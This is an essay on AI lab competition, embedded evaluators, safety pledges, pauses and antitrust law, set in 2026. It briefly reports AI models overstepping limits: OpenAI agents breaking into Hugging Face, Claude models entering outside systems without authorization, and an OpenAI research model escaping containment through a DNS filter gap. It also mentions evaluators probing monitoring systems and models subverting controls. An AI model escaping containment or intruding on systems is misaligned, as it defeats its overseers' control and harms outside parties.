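One weakness of the banking comparison is that American bank examiners can legally inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, whereas an invited evaluator such as METR has only the powers its host allows. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and it isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations,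 but the companies give it free access to their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Gyges is right that METR couldn't force Anthropic to do anything, but it could still inform rivals, and they would notice if Anthropic ended METR's access. A law giving evaluators a right of entry would stop developers from revoking access, but it wouldn't resolve the shortage of staff or the social ties.

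The earliest trials were small. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved.

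By December both companies had gone further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into the company and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

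OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
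- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Charnock and colleagues list Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the executives at other labs who signaled general approval of the idea.

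The terms on which Apollo can publish matter to a rival as much as Apollo's access does. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which lets rivals learn something from the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

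The evaluators' independence matters too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. By this standard, Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than assurance for OpenAI's competitors.

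### METR's findings and Anthropic's secrets

METR published its first assessment based on this deeper access on November 5. Brinsa recounts that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis of test scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

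Readers have little chance of narrowing that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

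Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fairly good. If the evidence included ways to speed up AI research, publishing it could have made the race faster. But the redactions also suited Anthropic commercially and left rivals to take METR's estimate largely on trust.

The main finding of METR's assessment is also about capability rather than conduct. A rival lab that read it would learn that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which is a reason to hurry. No law limited that pace, so METR had no compliance to report, and the assessment could do little to reassure a worried rival.

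The terms of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. But that review drew only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on much more sensitive data. Better access gives an evaluator stronger evidence, but it also leaves the company with more to hide, so heavy redaction doesn't necessarily mean that a lab has become less open.

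Labs could learn whether rivals comply without seeing their secrets if the same evaluator worked inside several labs, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluator could see each company's secrets and tell the others only whether that company met a common standard. Each lab would know from experience how thorough the evaluator was. The drawback, as with a single compulsory test, is that one flaw in the evaluator's methods could affect every report, and several clean reports would then be little more evidence than one.

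Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, and companies could learn how their competitors handle safety. The companies find this hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Her argument is convincing for evidence about safety practices, but a confidential check followed by a public finding seems safer for evidence about how to speed up research. Charnock and colleagues propose a workable compromise in which the company can redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redactions matter to its conclusions.

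### What rivals can learn from current laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company that lies about following its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a business of this size.

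Rivals see only part of this information. The frameworks and model reports are public, but companies may redact trade secrets. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential and publishes an annual summary that doesn't name the companies. A lab could therefore learn what a rival had promised, but not how many incidents, if any, the rival had reported.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A lab would learn roughly as much about its rivals' compliance from it as from the California law.

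The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. As Charnock and colleagues note, the code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the models. But the full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most. The Commission can impose fines, so a lab that trusted it could be somewhat reassured if its rivals weren't fined. A lack of fines is weaker evidence than a published finding, because it doesn't show whether the Commission investigated and found nothing or didn't investigate.

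An Illinois law, SB 315, comes closer to what a rival needs. Charnock and colleagues point out that it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. But the auditor would check each developer against a framework that the developer wrote itself.

None of these laws limits how fast a lab may advance its models. A developer could obey all four and still race, so its rivals could not use proof of compliance to determine whether it was racing, which is what they most need to know.

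### Amodei's five principles

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already argued for going beyond transparency. He proposed that independent testers examine powerful models for four kinds of danger and that the government be able to block a release. Anthropic's accompanying framework would require a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator with no financial ties to the company. According to The Decoder, the framework also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

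In his November outline for legislation, Amodei set out five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.
5. The law must pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would strengthen the checks. The speed limits and the pacing requirement would add a duty not to race, which the existing laws lack.

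The outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help build its successor. An evaluator could verify this wait without revealing much about the model's capability. The evaluator would need to know when the model was ready and when the lab first used it for research on the next one. METR has already used similar information. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's November assessment was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees.

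It is hard to decide what counts as helping. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in the training software is using it to build its successor, if only slightly. A lab would also want to use its best model for safety research during the wait, and some of that work might improve the next model too. Without clear definitions, two honest labs could follow the rule differently and each conclude that the other was cheating. Even with clear definitions, a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct months of use from whatever records the lab had kept, while an embedded evaluator could observe that use as it happened.

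## Pledges made without a law and what came of them

Frontier labs have made public promises about safety since 2023, mostly without a law to enforce them. If the argument for a shared rule is right, labs should keep the easy promises, make the harder ones conditional on what rivals do, and ask for a rule that covers everybody. Labs have done all three. But a lab that doesn't want to slow down might do the same, because it can also keep the easy promises and can safely ask for a law it doesn't expect to get.

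A pledge may fail to slow developers down because they can't be sure their rivals will slow down too, because racing carries no penalty, or because they don't want to slow down. Developers would respond differently to two events depending on which explanation is right.

| What is missing | If rivals visibly slow down, the lab | If the government proposes a strict rule for everyone, the lab |
|---|---|---|
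| Assurance about rivals | slows down too | accepts it |
| A penalty for racing | keeps racing | accepts it |
| The will to slow down | keeps racing | resists it or tries to weaken it |

A lab that would take care if it were assured that the others would too is in an assurance game. A lab that would cut corners even with that assurance, unless it faced a penalty, is in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that lacks the will to take care prefers a race to mutual care, so the argument's second premise does not hold for it.

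### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised at the White House to test their models before release, let outsiders test them, share information about risks and protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

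The Seoul promise was much stronger because it could in principle stop a lab altogether. But each company set its own limit and judged whether it had reached it, so rivals had little chance of telling whether the company had kept its promise. Neither set of pledges included a penalty for companies that broke them.

American policy then moved further from mandatory rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

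### Safety frameworks with an exit

Several companies wrote their doubts about rivals into their frameworks:

- **Anthropic.** In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a footnote covered the case of another developer reaching a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.
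- **Google DeepMind.** Its February 2025 framework warned that the company's use of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations "adopt similar protocols".
- **OpenAI.** In April 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly.

A sincere lab in an assurance game would want a clause like this because it loses most when it is careful alone, but a lab looking for an excuse would want one too. Readers can't tell the two apart from the wording, although a promise to announce any change makes the excuse harder to use quietly.

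Exit clauses also make each lab's promise depend on the others. If each of five labs has an independent 5 percent chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent. One careless lab can then release the other four, which would still be bound if their promises had no exit clauses.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, which is the clearest case of a lab abandoning a burdensome promise. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

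This nearly restates the third premise. Critics read the February decision differently. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the decision as part of their case, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

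The old exit clause partly supports the critics. It already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival behaved dangerously, but Anthropic had to point to such a rival first. Once it dropped the promise to pause, it no longer needed evidence about a rival. In Anthropic's defense, that evidence might come too late, since labs use new models internally long before outsiders see them.

Anthropic's stated reason fits either a lack of assurance that rivals would pause too or the lack of a penalty for continuing, because a lab would refuse to pause alone in both games. The critics think Anthropic lacked the will to pause. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what Anthropic would have done if its rivals had offered to pause too, and in February none had.

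### August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some training that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its rival Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

OpenAI's pause was a poor test of whether Anthropic needed only assurance that its rivals would hold back. If so, a visible pause by a leading rival should have made Anthropic more willing to hold back too. But OpenAI was repairing a failure of its own and had promised no lasting restraint, and Google, Meta and xAI hadn't paused. Anthropic may also have thought its own systems were safer, though by the end of September it had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without authorization.

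By September 11, Altman had told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, although agreement could be hard to reach, as Siddiqui (2026) recounts in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A lab with such a shortage gives up less by pausing, because it can use the chips freed by the pause to serve customers. Altman's concern may still be sincere, but the shortage makes his willingness to pause weaker evidence of that.

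The public statements came the next day, Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz gives the times, all Eastern:

1. At 10 a.m., Amodei published his essay arguing that labs had to pace the frontier. He thought that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months.
2. About an hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.
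3. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".
4. At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct and added that the details needed "working through".

Nobody named a speed, a date or an amount of computing power. Only Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators took effect immediately, though Altman said OpenAI would do the same. After that Saturday, the four labs had all said publicly that they wanted a slower pace, but none of them knew what the others would do next.

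### Sacks dares the labs to go first

Late that night David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a former White House official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". (Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the companies they govern.)

The challenge was partly fair because, as ABC News pointed out, the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time. Altman conceded much the same when he said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

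The main reply is that both sincere and insincere labs would fail Sacks's test, since neither gains by being careful alone. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted the dare, they would still have faced competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

Commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic on other grounds. He imagined a lab that sees about an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if somebody else does. By its own estimate, that lab would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, so it can consistently keep building while asking for a rule that binds everyone. The weakness of this argument is that any lab can use it, including two rivals that each think they are the safer one.

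A made-up example shows how much an observer could learn from the dare. Suppose a lab has an even chance of sincerely wanting to slow down. Suppose also that a sincere lab would take a costly step alone 30 percent of the time, and an insincere one 10 percent of the time, for the publicity. If the lab takes the step, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50 to 75 percent, but if it doesn't, the chance falls only to 44 percent. Sacks was therefore right that action would be informative, but inaction is only weak evidence of bad faith, not the proof he took it to be.

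Within three months, both labs had taken steps that might count.

### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses. OpenAI linked its next pause to this escape in its incident report, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company stopped both training and testing its most capable models, and later said this had "a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

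OpenAI was evidently willing to stop at that point without a promise from a rival or a threat from a regulator, because the accident had changed its own estimate of the danger. This supports the idea that labs respond to risk, but it provides little evidence about whether they respond to one another.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Pressure from rivals may have made the executives impatient, or they may have misjudged the warnings. Knowing that Google was being careful would have helped only in the first case, while a duty to investigate such warnings, with a penalty for ignoring them, might have helped in both.

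The day after the escape, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and a shared way of reporting incidents. These would give labs better information about one another but leave each lab free to decide how to act on it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

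1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

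The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

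The Accord is quite sensible as internal governance, and a board that received honest reports from an outside auditor might well have taken OpenAI's earlier warnings more seriously. But it does much less to assure rivals, because the reports go to each company's own board. Even if every signatory followed the Accord perfectly, Anthropic's board would know whether Anthropic's controls worked but not whether OpenAI's did.

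The signatories also did not promise to limit their speed, which is why the race continues unchanged in Gan's model. A lab could sign and comply without wanting to slow down, so neither its signature nor its compliance is evidence that it wanted to. In this case, all three ingredients could have been missing.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord left open the possibility of turning its measures into law. If those meetings led to a common duty and a way of sharing results, they might eventually give labs the assurance they lack.

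### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

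The shared alerts improve on the Accord because labs would learn something about each other from them. But Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did the United States or China. OpenAI and Anthropic could honor the Paris Call completely and still have no more reason than before to expect restraint from Google. The phrase "where appropriate", like the exit clauses, also leaves each company to judge whether it has broken its pledge.

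Google and Meta had both signed the Accord six weeks earlier but did not join the Paris Call. Their absence doesn't show that they were unwilling to slow down, because the Call didn't require anyone to. They may have disliked the wording, or preferred not to join an agreement that their own government had stayed out of.

### The statements of November 30

The labs' leaders made public statements together again on November 30. Amodei published the second part of his essay, which set out five principles for legislation. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which labs would prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

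OpenAI complained that a lab has to make its safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow equivalent standards. A lab can therefore fall behind for being cautious, as OpenAI thought it had in September. OpenAI was making the argument for a shared rule, but it named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for a lab that broke the rule. Its proposal would tell a lab what its rivals had agreed to do, but not whether they were doing it.

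OpenAI suggested a common measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. It published its own scores and, as Reece (2026) observes in *Today's AI safety posts*, clearly wants Anthropic to do the same. Publishing scores would help labs agree on when a model had reached a threshold. But the scores measure capability rather than conduct, so publishing them could also push a lab that was behind to move faster.

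Reece, a software developer, thought that Amodei worried more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worried more about how much smarter than people it should get. The two proposals overlap, since Amodei also wants the power to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. But if each lab followed only its own proposal, each could sincerely conclude that the other was cheating. Anthropic would think a lab was racing if it advanced rapidly while staying under OpenAI's limit, and OpenAI would think the same of a lab that approached the limit slowly and then passed it.

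The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on pacing. Altman had described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. A government could settle the matter by choosing one of them, even if it imposed only mild penalties.

None had done so. VandeHei and Allen wrote on December 2 that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. They also reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Support for slowing down may therefore vary as much within labs as between them.

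### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's second essay also described the most substantial step any lab had taken alone without an accident to prompt it. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

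Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. But if a head start is worth what Gan's model says, a six-week delay would lower the chance of winning for one of three equal labs only from 33 to 31 percent. And if METR is right that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, a year with six weeks of no progress would still average about 1.8 times the company's earlier pace, and the delay won't stop all progress.

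Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. Another commenter on the forum post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Jacob Young, a third commenter, replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing. METR's staff inside Anthropic would be better able to check than either commenter.

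Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's trading has many causes, but if investors do welcome visible caution, it hurts a developer's competitive position less than the first premise implies.

Anthropic's other new measure comes closer to showing which explanation is right. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as experimental, so Anthropic may lengthen it.

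The gap between those numbers is what one would expect if a lab will accept more restraint when its rivals must accept it too, which is the argument for a shared rule. One would also expect the gap from a company that finds it easier to recommend a sacrifice than to make one. If Congress required the longer wait, Anthropic's lobbying over the details would be better evidence than either number of which explanation is right.

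That event would test whether labs have the will to slow down. To tell whether they lack assurance about their rivals or need the threat of a penalty, we would need a period in which every leading lab could see that all the others had slowed down without a law forcing them to. The closest case so far is OpenAI's pause in September followed by Anthropic's delay in November. Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons and didn't mention OpenAI's pause, though it may have made the delay easier. He also rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So even a lab that trusted every American rival might want to slow down only a little.

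## Antitrust law and the charge of regulatory capture

Rival labs could try to bind themselves without a legislature by signing a contract that takes effect once all of them have signed, but that contract might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", and a promise among competitors to slow the development of their best products looks a lot like one.

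*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how courts might treat such a promise. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

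The labs might not do much better under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them, since the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who buy nothing from the labs, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

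### What labs may do together

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange their restraint. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. The table adds to this comparison how much each arrangement would reassure a rival.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Assurance for rivals |
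|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work | Fairly good |
| The labs sign an agreement to pause | High, because it may be illegal per se | Good only if a court would enforce it |
| A statute requires every lab to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Good if the government enforces it |

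Commitments, notices to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating make a private pause agreement effective, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove the agreement was illegal. Courts also won't enforce an illegal contract, so a lab that broke the pact would face no penalty under it.

Antitrust plaintiffs can win treble damages, or three times their losses. Suppose two labs in the assurance game hold back under a private pact, and each expects to lose 1 point to lawsuits. Mutual care is then worth 9 points to each lab instead of 10, and a lab must be 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 67 percent, before it does better by holding back too. If the expected loss is 2 points, a lab gains nothing by holding back even when it is certain that its rival will, so a law meant to protect customers can remove the labs' incentive to stop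 racing.

### The subscribers' suit

On September 18, 2026, six days after the labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a coordinated slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They are asking the federal court in Northern California for treble damages and an injunction. No ruling had been reported by early December.

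The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and emphasize three events:

1. Amodei wrote in his September 12 essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
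2. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work on shared confidence in safety.
3. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and going ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that openly asks whether its plan is legal will be worse off than one that keeps quiet.

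The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to show what the labs agreed to do, because none of the September 12 statements specified a speed or a date. That vagueness also kept the statements from reassuring rivals. More precise promises would have given the labs more assurance, but they would also have strengthened the plaintiffs' case. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more, but that depends on what the companies discussed, because joint safety testing is much easier to defend than a shared release schedule.

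Huamani notes that the plaintiffs object only to a private agreement among labs to slow down, not to a lab slowing down by itself or to labs asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. The suit therefore doesn't weaken the argument for a public rule, and if it succeeds, a public rule will be one of the few ways left to slow every lab at once.

### A waiver, guidance or a law

Amodei and Altman disagree less than their statements suggest. Altman was talking about starting safety work, and he also welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements. Miller similarly finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver implies. Amodei also wanted common limits on the rate of progress, and he called some of the coordination needed for pacing "legally challenging". Labs can probably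 compare safety tests without a waiver, but agreeing on a rate of progress without one is much riskier.

Politicians in Washington have mostly been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one when the subscribers sued. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

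Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. The two requests are consistent, because an exemption and a law are alternative ways to bind every competitor. But only an exemption lets the labs choose the limit themselves. Ferguson's suspicion would be well founded if a lab lobbied hard for the exemption and then fought the law.

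The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' expertise, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier for an agency to withdraw if the technology changes.

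One panelist thought the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to keep AI safe, and concluded that the best policy was to regulate AI in advance. The argument for a shared rule leads to the same conclusion, but this panelist reached it from distrust of the labs.

Developers currently have little guidance. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to cover AI safety. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that Congress could copy the existing exemption for companies that share cybersecurity information.

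Guidance would indicate how federal agencies are likely to act, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue the labs. That risk may be acceptable for joint testing, but it probably isn't for a pact on speed, where the labs most need help.

A statute avoids the antitrust problem because a lab that slows down to comply with the law has not agreed to anything with its rivals. The labs may lobby for the statute together, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust liability. Official encouragement protects labs less. The White House Accord created no legal duties, so signatories that agreed among themselves to slow down couldn't claim that the law required it.

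### How a rule could protect the leaders

Cartels are hard to sustain because their members cheat and newcomers undercut them. A public, verified and enforced limit on AI development could solve both problems for AI developers at the taxpayer's expense, so the charge of regulatory capture deserves a serious answer even from people who think the danger from AI is real.

In the payoff tables, two labs that stop racing go from 4 points each to 10, but the tables don't show whether that gain comes from avoiding a disaster or from overcharging customers.

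A company can profit from a rule that burdens it if the rule hurts its competitors more, which economists call "raising rivals' costs." Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. If the law drives out enough start-ups to bring the large lab an extra $100 million in profit, the lab gains $80 million after paying the cost of the law. Its willingness to accept the burden therefore proves very little about its motives.

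VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks made this objection to Amodei's November proposals. He called them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, and thought they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A speed limit could protect the leader even if compliance cost nothing. If the leader is a year ahead of a follower and a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower will need two years to get to where the leader is today. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure the labs, but a customer hoping for more competition could read this as a warning.

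Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which he sees as winning the race, and that the company wants the government to require testing and auditing it already does. He also doubts that evaluators inside a lab would stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the lab's own funders pay them competitively, they have another conflict of interest. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

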